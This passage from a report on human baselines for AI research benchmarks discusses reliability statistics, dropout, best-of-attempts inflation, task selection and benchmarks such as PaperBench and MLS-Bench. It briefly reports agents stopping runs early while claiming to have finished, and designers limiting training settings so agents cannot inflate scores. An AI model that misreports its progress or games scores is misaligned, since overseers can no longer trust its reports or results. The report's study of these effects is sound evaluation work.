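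The scoring rules also rewarded something other than what the published baseline measures, which is the share of problems solved. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each area in which they solved anything. The top three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000. A team that wanted to win could sensibly have spent its last hour on one advanced problem instead of a general problem it was more likely to solve. This would have lowered its share for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability.

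Because 70% of the competition problems were research-level, compared with 40% of the full benchmark, Epoch AI reweighted the results. This raised the team average from 19% to about 30% and the teams' combined score from 35% to 52%. But the same method gives o4-mini-medium 37%, although it scored 19% on the full benchmark. The adjusted human scores are therefore probably too high as well, and the competition is a better measure of how these teams did that day than of how mathematicians would do on FrontierMath.

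### Whether people may use AI

FrontierMath and Soohak both banned AI assistance. A ban ensures that the human score measures what people can do by themselves, but it also compares the AI system with researchers who work without AI, and few still do. Many people who write code for a living now use AI tools every day, so a ban takes away a familiar tool, and they may be out of practice without it.

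Banning AI can distort recruitment, as METR found when it measured how much AI speeds up software developers. METR asked developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. In the second study, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, more people declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

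This probably made METR's estimates of the speed-up too low (18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones). The effect on a human baseline is less clear. A benchmark has fixed tasks, so participants cannot hold any back, but they can still refuse to join. Those who agree to work without AI may be unusually good at it, which would raise the human score, or they may be willing only because they have fewer other offers, which would lower it. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, which could also help benchmark designers who want to keep a ban on AI use.

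Bans are also difficult to enforce. Soohak had to ask participants to avoid AI-assisted search features as well as chatbots. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* disabled copying and pasting, ran scripts to detect bots and told participants that using AI would lead to immediate rejection. Such measures may work for a short online quiz but are much less practical for a week of programming on someone's own computer. Undetected use will usually raise the human score, and a careless reader would credit the participants with the model's work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let participants search for information with AI tools but not rely on them exclusively. This rule is realistic and easy to follow, but researchers can't tell how much of the resulting score came from the person.

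If designers let participants use AI, they compare the AI system with a human-AI pair. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that the field should run more of these tests, which they call "centaur evaluations", because such tests steer developers towards helping people instead of replacing them. If designers also test the AI alone on the same tasks, they can see whether the person still adds anything. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) made this comparison for data science. Teams competed for ten days with any AI tools, and the organisers later worked out where AI systems working alone would have ranked among them.

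*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on work closer to AI research, testing whether models can build AI agents for businesses. The participant interviews a simulated client, explores the client's data and builds a system, which the benchmark scores on new cases. Each of the seven tasks had two human participants, neither of whom had written it, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model used by the agent they competed against.

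On a scale from 0 to 1, the people averaged about 0.58 and the agent 0.54. The agent beat the human average on three tasks and fell short on four, one of them by only 0.01. The difference was clearest in the interviews, where people drew out 83% of the client's requirements and Opus 4.8 drew out 59% by itself. Asking more questions may explain some of the human lead, but among models of similar strength, those that learned more from the client did not consistently build better systems.

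The small lead may also be partly due to software, because the people worked in Claude Code while the agent ran in the benchmark's own scaffold. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59% on the benchmark's main measure in Claude Code and between 45% and 56% in the benchmark's scaffold. Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code, but they did not compare those results with the people's. That comparison would have come closer to isolating the human contribution.

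Srivastava and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.81 between human and agent scores across tasks, which suggests that the same tasks are hard for both. But there are only seven tasks, and much of the correlation comes from a banking task on which everyone did badly. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.46. The people also had the agent's own model as their assistant, so we should expect some similarity.

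Whether participants may use AI should depend on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. A safety threshold that refers to researchers as they worked before AI tools became common needs a baseline from people working without AI. A company deciding whether it still needs researchers should compare the AI system with researchers who use AI, because those are the people it would otherwise employ. Designers who can afford it should test people with AI, people without AI and the AI system alone. They should also record which model the assisted group used, because that group's score will go out of date as the tools improve.

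### Quality control and unfinished attempts

Cowley and colleagues recommend attention checks, simple items that anyone who reads the instructions will get right. These protect the baseline from people who click through a test for the money, whose low scores would make the AI system look better. The checks must not test the ability that the benchmark measures, because removing people for answering the benchmark questions badly would let designers set the baseline themselves.

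Low human scores can also come from a faulty answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, recruited 240 people to answer 300 questions from ten existing benchmarks. On 27% of the questions, fewer than half of the participants agreed with the key. Several of those benchmarks involve moral or social judgements, on which disagreement is normal, while research tasks often have firmer answers. Still, if competent people keep failing the same item, designers should check the item for errors before attributing the failures to the participants.

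The human baseline can depend heavily on how designers score participants who give up. Suppose ten people attempt a task and six finish with an average score of 70, while four quit with partial work worth 20 each. If the designers leave out the four, the human baseline is 70. If they score the partial work, it is 50, and if they give zero for quitting, it is 42. An AI system that scores 45 would be above human level only under the last rule. Leaving people out makes sense when a server failed or someone fell ill, but not when the task was too hard for them, so designers need to ask why each person stopped.

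Many people who drop out never appear in the results. More than 400 people registered for the AgentDS competition, and 80 took part in a successful submission. Some of the others probably never started, but those who tried and failed are missing from the human results, which makes human performance look stronger.

Dropouts distort measurements of time as well. *Think Fast* collected 733 human attempts but used only the 495 successful ones to estimate how long each problem takes. People who fail at a hard problem are often those who would have needed the longest, so the estimates for hard problems are probably too short. This makes the problems that AI models solve seem like less human work than they are. A better method would count someone who gives up after three hours as needing more than three hours.

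Agents also stop early. In PaperBench, most models frequently ended their runs before the time was up, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and changed the prompts to encourage step-by-step work, o1's average score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Designers who do this for an agent should give people a comparable push, such as a bonus for using the full time. They should also apply the same rule to failed attempts by people and agents. AppSci-Bench's main measure gives a failed build zero, but its human comparison averages three successful builds by the agent, so a failed build would not have lowered the agent's average.

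## How many people and tasks a reliable measurement needs

Even under fair conditions, one person's result on one research task is weak evidence of that person's skill. A high score may come from skill, from a task that happened to suit the person, or from luck with one experiment. Designers cannot tell which from a single attempt, so they need results from more tasks.

### The reliability formula

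Education researchers and psychologists have a standard way to calculate how many tasks are enough. It uses variance, a measure of how widely numbers are spread. Skill variance is the spread in people's long-run averages, meaning the averages they would reach over a very large number of similar tasks. The rest of the variance comes from fit between person and task (the technical term is person-by-task interaction) and from noise, such as luck or a bad day. If everyone attempts the same n tasks, the reliability of their average scores is:

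reliability = skill variance / (skill variance + (person-by-task and noise variance) / n)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the skill variance is 1 and the combined person-by-task and noise variance on a single task is 4. Reliability is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for one task, 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 for eight and 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for sixteen. If skill, person-by-task effects and noise are all normally distributed, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people is the more skilled one about 65% of the time after one task, 80% after eight and 85% after sixteen.

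Sixteen tasks are affordable if each takes 15 minutes. If each takes 48 hours, like the longest attempts in PaperBench, one person would need about 19 weeks of full-time work, costing about $77,000 at $100 an hour.

Repeating a task is often cheaper than building a new one, but it only reduces noise. If the illustrative 4 is split into 2 for the fit between person and task and 2 for noise, one attempt at each of eight tasks still gives a reliability of 0.67, but two attempts at each of four tasks give 0.57, and eight attempts at a single task give 0.31. Even endless attempts at one task could not raise reliability above 0.33, because a person who happens to suit that task would suit it every time. Similarly, designers can cheaply run an AI system many times on each task, which gives a precise score for those tasks but doesn't show how the system would do on others.

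### Evidence from practical tests

*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) estimated these variances for five practical tests. Three tested schoolchildren on maths or science, with exercises such as finding out which paper towel absorbs the most water. The other two tested Marine Corps riflemen and Navy machinists on parts of their jobs.

The reliability of a single task ranged from 0.12 to 0.32, so the variance from fit and noise was roughly two to seven times the skill variance. The illustrative value of 4 is therefore realistic for tests like these. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 8 tasks on California's school science test and 35 on the Marine Corps test. Trained scorers agreed closely, so the choice of scorer hardly affected the results, but people who judge research may not agree as closely.

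Shavelson and colleagues object to making tasks more alike in order to use fewer of them, because the tasks would then represent the subject less well. Making tasks more alike also may not reduce the number needed. In one exercise, children worked out what was inside six black boxes by connecting them to circuits, and even on these similar tasks, which children did best changed from box to box.

None of these tests involved research, so the figures could be too high or too low for research. A week-long task combines many small decisions, so some of the luck should even out. But one bad choice of direction on the first day can ruin the whole week's work.

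The tests also show how hard it is to separate fit from noise. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* reports a 1997 objection from Cronbach and three colleagues that if people attempt each task only once, an apparent good fit between person and task may just reflect a good day. In Shavelson and colleagues' data, 26 of the children had done two tasks in both May and October. Lasting fit accounted for 32% of the variation in their scores. Another 59% came from changes between the two dates in which task a child did better on. A child who seemed better suited to one task in May often seemed better suited to the other in October. Only 4% came from overall skill, a share that is unusually low because nearly all of these children scored high.

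### When each person attempts only one task

The formula assumes that everyone attempts the same tasks. When tasks take days, each person usually attempts only one, as in TasteVal, which spread 24 experts over eight tasks. A high score can then come from an able person or an easy task, and the data do not show which.

Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, gives invented data in which an observer times five soldiers on three jobs: loading a revolver, clearing a stoppage and unloading the revolver. Clearing a stoppage takes less time because it has three steps and the other jobs have five each. This doesn't affect the ranking if every soldier does all three jobs, but if each did only one, whoever had to clear the stoppage would probably look fastest. The variance is 20 between jobs and 14.1 between soldiers, so a soldier's time on a single job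 would depend more on the job than on the soldier.

If task difficulty in the earlier example also had a variance of 2, the reliability of one score from a randomly assigned task would fall from 0.2 to 1/(1 + 4 + 2), or 0.14. Assigning several people to each task helps only partly. Three people on the same task can be compared with one another, but the differences between their scores still combine skill, fit and luck. If the three people on another task score lower on average, that task may be harder, or they may be weaker researchers.

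Designers can better separate task difficulty from people's skill by having some people attempt two or more tasks. If the same five people score lower on task B than on task A, B is probably harder, and the designers can adjust the scores of people who attempted only one of them. A short exercise that everyone completes can also show whether stronger people were assigned to one of the tasks. At a minimum, designers can assign tasks at random, which stops stronger people from systematically ending up on particular tasks but doesn't reveal who is skilled.

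Most benchmarks compare an AI system with a group, so they don't need to rank individuals, and a group's average is easier to estimate. With the same illustrative variances, a single attempt varies around the group's average on that task with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. If 24 people each make one attempt, their average has a variance of 5/24, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.9 standard deviations of skill. This is precise enough to show that a system is far above or below the typical expert, but not that it is slightly better. Halving the margin would take 96 people.

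Recruiting more people for the same tasks does not show whether the system's lead would hold on other tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn found that most of the uncertainty in their results came from the choice of tasks. Similarly, Shavelson and colleagues calculated that estimating a school's average science score with a reliability of about 0.8 would take 15 tasks with 50 pupils, and still 12 tasks with 100 pupils.

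### Taking the best of several attempts

Designers with several human attempts at each task can average the scores or keep the best one, as PaperBench and TasteVal did. Keeping the best raises the human baseline by an amount that depends on how many attempts there are and how much their scores differ.

Suppose experts attempt a task scored as a ratio, such as how many times faster they make a program, and the logarithms of their scores are normally distributed. Suppose also that one standard deviation is a factor of two, so about two-thirds of experts score between half and double the typical expert's score. On average, the better of two random draws from a normal distribution is 1/√π, or 0.56, standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 3/(2√π), or 0.85. The better of two experts therefore scores about 2^0.56, or 1.5, times as much as a typical expert, and the best of three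 about 2^0.85, or 1.8, times as much.

The table gives the same calculation for other cases. Each entry is the best score as a multiple of a typical expert's.

| Attempts | One standard deviation is a factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Adding tasks does not remove the inflation that comes from taking the best of several attempts. Taking the best of three attempts on each of a hundred tasks gives a very precise baseline that is still about 1.8 times as high as a typical expert's performance. The inflation also varies between tasks if some have two attempts and others have five.

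A best attempt is weaker evidence of the skill of the person who made it. Suppose again that skill accounts for only 20% of the variance in log-scores. The best scorer among three experts, who scored 1.8 times as much as a typical expert, would on average score only about 1.1 times as much on a new task (2^(0.2 × 0.85)), because most of the advantage came from fit and luck. If different people win on different tasks, a baseline built from the winning attempts may be higher than any single participant could sustain.

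The best attempt is the right reference when, in practice, several people would try the problem and only the best result would matter. For example, a company that wants a faster training method can have three engineers work on it separately and use whichever version runs fastest. The comparison should then include the cost of all three attempts, and the AI system should get three attempts too. Designers should also choose the winner using only information the company would have at the time, because choosing by the final test score relies on hindsight that a real team lacks. Using the best attempt can also make sense if the poor attempts came from faulty equipment or a lack of effort, although it is better to fix those problems.

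The average is the right reference for claims about a typical researcher, such as whether an AI system could replace one or how much work it does per dollar. The average is also less affected by chance than the best result. In the example, the best of three attempts varies about 30% more between groups of three than their average does. For ratio scores like these, the median or the average of the logarithms is better than the ordinary average, which one exceptional result can pull up.

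*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify a human baseline if it is neither an average nor calculated in the same way as the AI system's score. Publishing every human attempt is simpler, because readers can then calculate both the average and a score that uses the same method as the AI system's.

### How much researchers differ

The factor of two above is an assumption, and the real spread among researchers could be much larger. Most of the evidence comes from publication counts. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) describes the best-known pattern, which Alfred Lotka found in 1926 by counting chemists' publications and physicists' contributions. The number of people with n contributions was about 1/n² of the number with one, and about 60% of contributors had only one. If the pattern held exactly, about 6% would have ten or more.

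*On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957) reported that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they can run a mile. Shockley suggested that research output is the product of several largely independent factors, so moderate advantages multiply. Someone twice as strong as a colleague on each of three factors would produce eight times as much. Zener (1970) reported that a three-factor version of this model, with the factors interpreted as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive, fitted Shockley's data very well. But the samples were too small to distinguish this model from others that also predict a skewed distribution, so the fit is little evidence for those three factors in particular.

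Publication counts also measure much more than skill. A successful paper can bring funding, students and collaborators, which make the next paper easier. Mathematical models of this process can produce a similarly skewed distribution even when everyone starts out equal. Later research found that only a tiny fraction of scientists sustain a publishing career, and a post about it on the blog The Incidental Economist suggests that science may be wasting a great deal of talent. If so, some people with short publication records could have done much more with better opportunities.

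For these reasons, a fifty-fold difference in publications is a poor estimate of how much people would differ on a benchmark. Benchmark participants all get the same problem, time and computing power, which removes many differences in opportunity. Jaffe and Sherburn still saw large variation among their experts, but with only about one attempt per expert, nobody can tell how much of it was due to skill.

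When the distribution is skewed, small samples often miss the exceptional people. If 2% of researchers are exceptional, a random sample of eight has a 15% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 24 has a 38% chance. To support a claim that an AI system outperforms the best researchers, a study therefore needs to select people for their exceptional records rather than slightly enlarge a random sample.

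### A test of research judgement for fellowship applicants

Selection for a research programme provides more direct evidence because many people take the same test. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, used such a test to select fellows for summer 2026. Its unsigned analysis, *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, covers about 394 applicants who evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a two-part exercise. The outcome was whether at least one "stream", a mentor or group of mentors, put the applicant on its ranked list of candidates.

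Applicants ranked by at least one stream outscored unranked applicants in about 63% of all possible pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant (the AUC, with a 95% interval of 57% to 69%). A test with no predictive value would give 50%. Streams ranked 47% of the applicants in the top grade and 12% of those in the bottom grade. The two groups' scores still overlapped widely. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* gives average scores of 54.2 for ranked applicants and 50.4 for the others.

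The test did about as well as a composite score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills that MATS calculated from the applications. The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should in principle help. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the test to the composite raised the AUC by about 0.05, but the 95% interval for the increase just includes zero.

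Mentors' rankings may also make the test look better than it is. If mentors used the scores to choose applicants, the test would predict their choices even if it measured nothing useful. The graders flagged 24 applicants for cheating with AI, and streams ranked only three of them, although the group scored as high as the top grade. MATS takes this as a sign that streams considered more than the score, which implies that they could see the results.

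Selection also narrowed the range of applicants, which makes any predictor harder to assess. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite had an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical research track, 0.68 among the 791 who reached the mentors' review, and 0.62 among those who took the test. The drop is partly an artefact of MATS using the composite to decide who reached the mentors, since applicants who didn't reach them had almost no chance of being ranked. But the remaining applicants were also more alike, which made the differences between them harder to detect with the composite.

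MATS argues that the test's own AUC is too high because the people who took it had stronger applications than those who did not. This is uncertain, because if the test-takers were also more alike in research judgement, the test would look less predictive than it would in a broader group.

The same narrowing affects human baselines. If designers recruit only from leading laboratories, skill variance may fall from 1 to 0.5 while the combined variance from fit and noise stays at 4. Eight tasks would then give a reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.67. Such a group can still provide a good average for experts at those laboratories, but it is harder to tell which of them are better.

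Scores on the two parts of the test had a correlation of 0.64. If the parts counted as separate tasks, the test's reliability would be about 0.78. But applicants did both parts on the same scenario, so someone who knew the subject would have had an advantage on both, and the reliability for research judgement in general is probably lower. MATS (2026), a summary of selection across five groups of fellows, suggests dropping one of the parts because they overlap. Replacing it with a second, unrelated scenario would be a better use of applicants' time, according to the reliability formula.

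Even if the test perfectly predicted mentors' rankings, that would not show that it measures research ability. MATS did not yet have evaluations of the summer 2026 fellows. In earlier groups, scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later evaluations of those fellows. According to the summary, information from applications explains at most about 25% of the variance in those evaluations, although its own figures for three groups are 8%, 34% and 26%. Some of the weakness in these relationships is expected, because only admitted applicants received evaluations.

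## Selecting research tasks

Every benchmark of research ability uses a sample of the work researchers do. If the sample leaves out most of that work, adding more tasks of the same kind makes the score more precise but not a better measure of research ability.

### Sampling from the work of researchers

To draw a fair sample, designers would need a list of the kinds of research work and a rough idea of how much each matters. The eight people Owen interviewed described six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI now sorts its coding agents' work into six similar phases, using a framework from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US database of the tasks in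 each occupation, proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research. It argues that forecasters mostly extrapolate from what is easy to measure rather than from how close AI systems are to doing research.

The mix of tasks can greatly change a benchmark score. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents have a success rate of 79% on monitoring training runs and 25% on writing software to run finished models. At those rates, they would score about 74% on a benchmark with nine monitoring tasks for every software task, and about 30% if that ratio were reversed.

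One way to set the mix of tasks in a benchmark is by the hours researchers spend on each kind. This is useful to a company that wants to know how much labour it could save, but less useful for forecasting research progress, because it gives little weight to high-level planning.

Designers first need tasks that they can run and score, and each requirement rules out some kinds of research. Automatic scoring rules out open questions, because a program can check whether a model trains faster but not whether a line of research deserves another year. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, describes the tools for scoring completed tasks as mature. Novelty has no such clear measure, so tests of ideas rely on AI judges, human ratings or overlap with existing papers.

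A budget of a few hours per task excludes slow experiments and the decisions they require, such as whether to stop a disappointing training run on its third day. A limit of one GPU excludes effects that appear only in large models. Many machine-learning methods help at small scale but fail at larger scale, so a participant could win with an idea that no leading developer would use. Prime Intellect, which tested agents on a contest to speed up model training, is not convinced that methods developed this way would scale.

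Some of the most realistic tasks come from inside AI companies, which may not want to reveal their methods. If a company keeps its tasks secret, outsiders cannot look for mistakes in the scoring or give the same tasks to other people.

Most of these filters probably favour AI systems. According to *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents can match or beat human experts on short, well-defined tasks but do worse than them over long periods. A sample of only short, cheap, checkable tasks will therefore tend to make agents look closer to replacing researchers than they are.

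### What researchers wanted in such tests

Owen also asked the eight interviewees what a test of AI research ability should contain. For planning, they suggested open-ended work on a large project to improve a key metric, and research projects with obstacles, where the agent has to react to experimental results and propose follow-ups. For analysis, they suggested using existing data to work out a scaling law, a formula for how performance changes with model size or the amount of training. They also suggested improving a dataset over several rounds and monitoring training runs for problems. Two people stressed the work of spreading training over many machines, but nobody proposed a concrete test for it.

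The interviewees also commented on two draft tests. One was to implement sparse attention, a technique that reduces the computation a language model needs by having it compare fewer pairs of words. Five of the eight thought that an AI system able to automate similar work would significantly accelerate AI research. Six said the same about the other test, fixing an error in CUDA code, which runs on Nvidia's chips. The sceptics objected that the tasks were too simple and that the error was clear and easy to reproduce. Interviewees wanted errors from real projects, and variations on each task to show whether an agent succeeds consistently.

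Five interviewees suggested measuring how much AI tools increase researchers' productivity instead. The interviewees' preferences largely followed their forecasts. The two who expected the most automation wanted tests of agents working alone, and the two who expected the least were keenest on measuring productivity. Only eight people were interviewed, in 2024, when agents were far weaker, so their views cannot settle what a test should contain today. Designers have since acted on the suggestion to test open-ended performance improvement more often than the suggestion to include projects in which something goes wrong.

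Yilin Huang's 2026 position paper, cited by Jaffe and Sherburn, states its thesis in its title, *Why AI R&D Benchmarks Need to Measure Research Judgment Separately*. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test how well models select experiments, agrees with Chan and colleagues that existing benchmarks mainly test engineering. A combined score can also hide a large difference between abilities. For example, Curie, an AI system that carries out computational experiments, passed 97.9% of the checks on experimental design but reached the correct conclusion only 36.1% of the time, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks.

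Separate tests also have a weakness, because an idea can look good but fail when someone tries it. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites evidence of a gap between how well ideas score and how well they work in practice. A test of judgement therefore still needs a person or agent to carry out the chosen experiments.

### Criteria that conflict

Designers usually want several things from a task at once (TasteVal's designers had six criteria), and some of these are hard to combine.

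Realistic tasks tend to take a lot of resources to check. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) mentions that the developer of Qwen3.8-Max reports a score of 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev. This lighter version of PaperBench grades the code an agent writes but doesn't check whether the code runs or reproduces the paper's results. This saves a lot of computing, but a model can come close to full marks without showing that its replications work.

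A truly new research question has no human result to compare against, so many designers take a published paper and hide its main contribution. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) does this for 48 computer science tasks. It deletes the contribution from each paper's released code, and agents must beat the deleted code. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passes 58% of its runs. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) similarly withholds the methods of five papers. *AIRS-Bench* (Chaurasia, Charnalia and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 tasks from papers with leading results, and agents beat the best human result on four.

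These tasks have a clear human reference, but the original researchers did some of the agent's work by choosing the problem. Unlike those researchers, the agent can also infer from being given the task that a solution exists and roughly which part of the code to change.

Research competitions partly solve this problem, because their tasks were unsolved when people attempted them and the human results are on record. *MLRC-Bench* used seven such competitions in 2025. The best agent tested closed only 9.3% of the gap between the starting solution and the top human result.

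Tasks also need to let experts make progress while leaving room for scores above expert level. The human baseline can't measure how much experts differ in ability if they all score zero, and an AI system can't show that it is better than them if they all get full marks. RE-Bench achieved a reasonable balance. It includes 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts on seven research engineering tasks. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the designers' own strong solutions. Leaving room at the top is easier with a measure such as training time, which can keep improving, than with a pass-or-fail task.

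The last conflict is between a few long tasks and many short ones. AutoResearchExam, from Bespoke Labs, has 29 machine-learning research tasks that last 24 hours each. Having one person work the full time on each task would take 696 hours and cost about $70,000 at $100 an hour. The same money would pay for twelve times as many two-hour tasks, which would give a more reliable average. But Bespoke Labs argues that short tests miss how agents use feedback, since an agent that starts behind can overtake one that improves more slowly. If so, the short tasks would precisely measure a different ability. One compromise is to use many short tasks and a few long ones, and check whether both rank the participants in the same order.

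### How filtering by success biases the comparison

Designers often test candidate tasks on a model and discard those it solves. This keeps the benchmark hard, but it also biases the comparison against that model. Suppose that people and a model each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks, including 40 that both solve. If the designers discard the 60 that the model solved, 40 tasks remain. People score 50% on these and the model scores 0%, even though they tied on the full set.

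Filtering by human success also favours people, as it did with GPQA's expert validators. If the designers keep only the 60 tasks that people solved, and the model solved 40 of those, people score 100% and the model scores 67%. Designers who filter this way to remove impossible or faulty tasks should not use the same attempts as the human baseline.

The bias is usually smaller in practice, because a model that failed a task once may solve it on a second attempt. But this also means the score can rise on a retest even though the model has not improved. The bias affects other models less, especially if they come from a different developer and have different weaknesses. When OpenAI built FrontierScience, a benchmark of science questions, it discarded some tasks that its own models had solved, so it expects the results to be somewhat biased against those models compared with others.

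Researchers mostly publish methods that worked, so a benchmark built from published papers compares all of an agent's runs, including the failures, with only the successful human attempts. If just one in ten researchers who tried a problem made progress, an agent that beats the published result in a fifth of its runs could still be doing better than those researchers as a group.

Designers can avoid most of this by choosing tasks before anyone attempts them. If they have to filter, they can use one group of people and models to select the tasks and another for the comparison. They can also publish scores on the whole pool of candidate tasks, so readers can see how much the filter changed the results.

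### Kaggle competitions and general methods

Kaggle is a website where organisations post datasets and people compete to build the most accurate model. In 2024, OpenAI turned 75 past competitions into a benchmark called MLE-bench. *When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that the designers grouped the competitions by how long they take, excluding model training time, from under two hours to more than ten. The agent writes code, trains a model and runs it on test data. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have placed high enough on the original leaderboard.

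Kaggle's leaderboards provide a large human reference group at almost no cost, but the group includes students and hobbyists as well as professionals, and they often have months to refine their entries. Medal thresholds also vary with the size of the competition. Bronze goes to the top 40% when there are fewer than 250 teams, but only to the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more. An agent can also use models and software that did not exist when an older competition closed, so some of its medals may be due to better tools.

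When MLE-bench launched, the best combination of model and scaffold won medals in 16.9% of its Kaggle competitions. Two years later, developers also use the benchmark as a target for training. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained on automatically generated machine-learning tasks. On MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 competitions, it performs about as well as larger leading models. Developers can evidently produce practice material for this type of task in bulk, which makes a high score weaker evidence of general research ability. However, the model also improved on some other kinds of task.

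Unlike a Kaggle entry, a useful new method has to work on more than one dataset. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent such methods. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent may change only the code for one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimizer, which adjusts a model during training. To prevent agents from raising their scores by training for longer or building a bigger model, the designers limit the settings that all methods share, such as the length of training, and cap the model's size where the agent can change its structure. To check that the rules leave enough freedom, they also rewrite the best published methods under the same restrictions and reject the task if these methods no longer perform as well as they did in the original papers.

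These published methods are the human reference. For each measure, the worst of them gets a score of 0 and the best gets 0.5. If a measure has no natural maximum, and t is how far a result lies above the worst method as a multiple of the best method's lead over it, the formula simplifies to

score = (3^t − 1) / (3^t + 1)

A result that matches the best published method has t = 1 and scores 0.5, while a result with t = 2 scores 0.8. Each task tests the method in at least three settings, such as different datasets, and combines the scores with a geometric mean, so a bad result in any setting greatly lowers the overall score. A method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.4 overall, even though it beat the best published method in two of the three settings.

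The reference may be harder to match than it seems. If one published method is best in the first setting and another in the second, no single human method scores 0.5 overall. An agent that falls a little short of 0.5 could still have the best all-round method.

The designers also had to fit the tasks within limited compute. One pass through the full benchmark takes about 705 H100 GPU-hours, and a 30-task version takes about 99. When they shrink an experiment, they require the published methods to rank in the same order as in the original papers. This check is sensible, but it only validates the smaller experiment for known methods, and a new method could do well in it and still fail at full scale.

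Lyu and colleagues found that agents were far from reliably matching the human methods, even though the agents could read those methods' complete code. The agents were better at tuning than at inventing, and more attempts, computing power or background information did not fix this. The models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest. MLS-Bench also has no human baseline in the usual sense, because nobody gave people the same tasks under the same limits. The published methods may have taken researchers months to develop, so an agent could score below 0.5 and still do better than most researchers would in a day.

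### Open challenges and real research sessions

Unlike in MLS-Bench, agents in FrontierML, which the start-up Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, aren't told how their work will be measured. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, each agent receives one of 25 open research challenges, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network. The agent has 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs, research papers and datasets. It has to devise its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them, and a hidden evaluation then scores the final model or method.

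This comes closer to real research, where choosing a misleading measure can waste weeks. It also makes a low score harder to interpret, since the agent may have used a poor method or tested a good one badly. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average of the five models tested, at 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No model reached what Synthetic Sciences calls the high-performance level on any challenge. But Radar Digital mentions no human baseline, and without one we can't tell whether a good researcher would reach that level in 12 hours.

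ARE-bench, also from November 2026, takes its 75 tasks from recorded sessions in which researchers used AI agents on their own projects. Lin and colleagues stop each session at a real request, such as repairing a failed experiment, and give the agent being tested a summary of the earlier requests that still apply. They also restore the project's files to their state at that point, including failed attempts and outdated versions. To be included, a task must have a research requirement supported by evidence in the record, medium or high difficulty, goals that a reader can recover from the session, and an outcome that a grader can check. The selection ignores whether the original agent succeeded, to avoid the bias that discarding solved tasks would introduce.

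A model passes a task only if it satisfies every item on a checklist. GPT-6.1-Sol passes 66.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passes 56.9%, while the other five models each pass less than 40%. Scores also vary by research stage. Kimi-K3 ranks third on coding and last on writing, so a benchmark covering only one of these stages would give a misleading picture of its ability.

Tidier tasks also leave out requirements that come from earlier decisions and existing files. Three models pass about 69% of the tasks when the graders' checklist covers only the requested output and general standards. When the graders add those requirements, the same work passes between 28% and 40% of the time. Some of this drop occurs simply because a longer checklist has more items to fail. But two models that were less than half a percentage point apart on the short checklist differ by almost 12 points on the full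 one, which suggests that the added requirements measure a real difference between models.

ARE-bench has no human baseline, which is a serious gap because its scoring is strict. The checklists average about 16 items, so a researcher who satisfied 95% of the items, with mistakes spread at random, would pass only about 45% of the tasks, well below GPT-6.1-Sol's pass rate. Actual researchers might do much better or worse, and the only way to find out is to give them the tasks.

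The sample also contains only work that researchers chose to hand to an agent. OpenAI seldom uses agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security. If the researchers in ARE-bench have similar habits, the benchmark will include few of the decisions they prefer to make themselves.

### Contamination and the cost of preventing it

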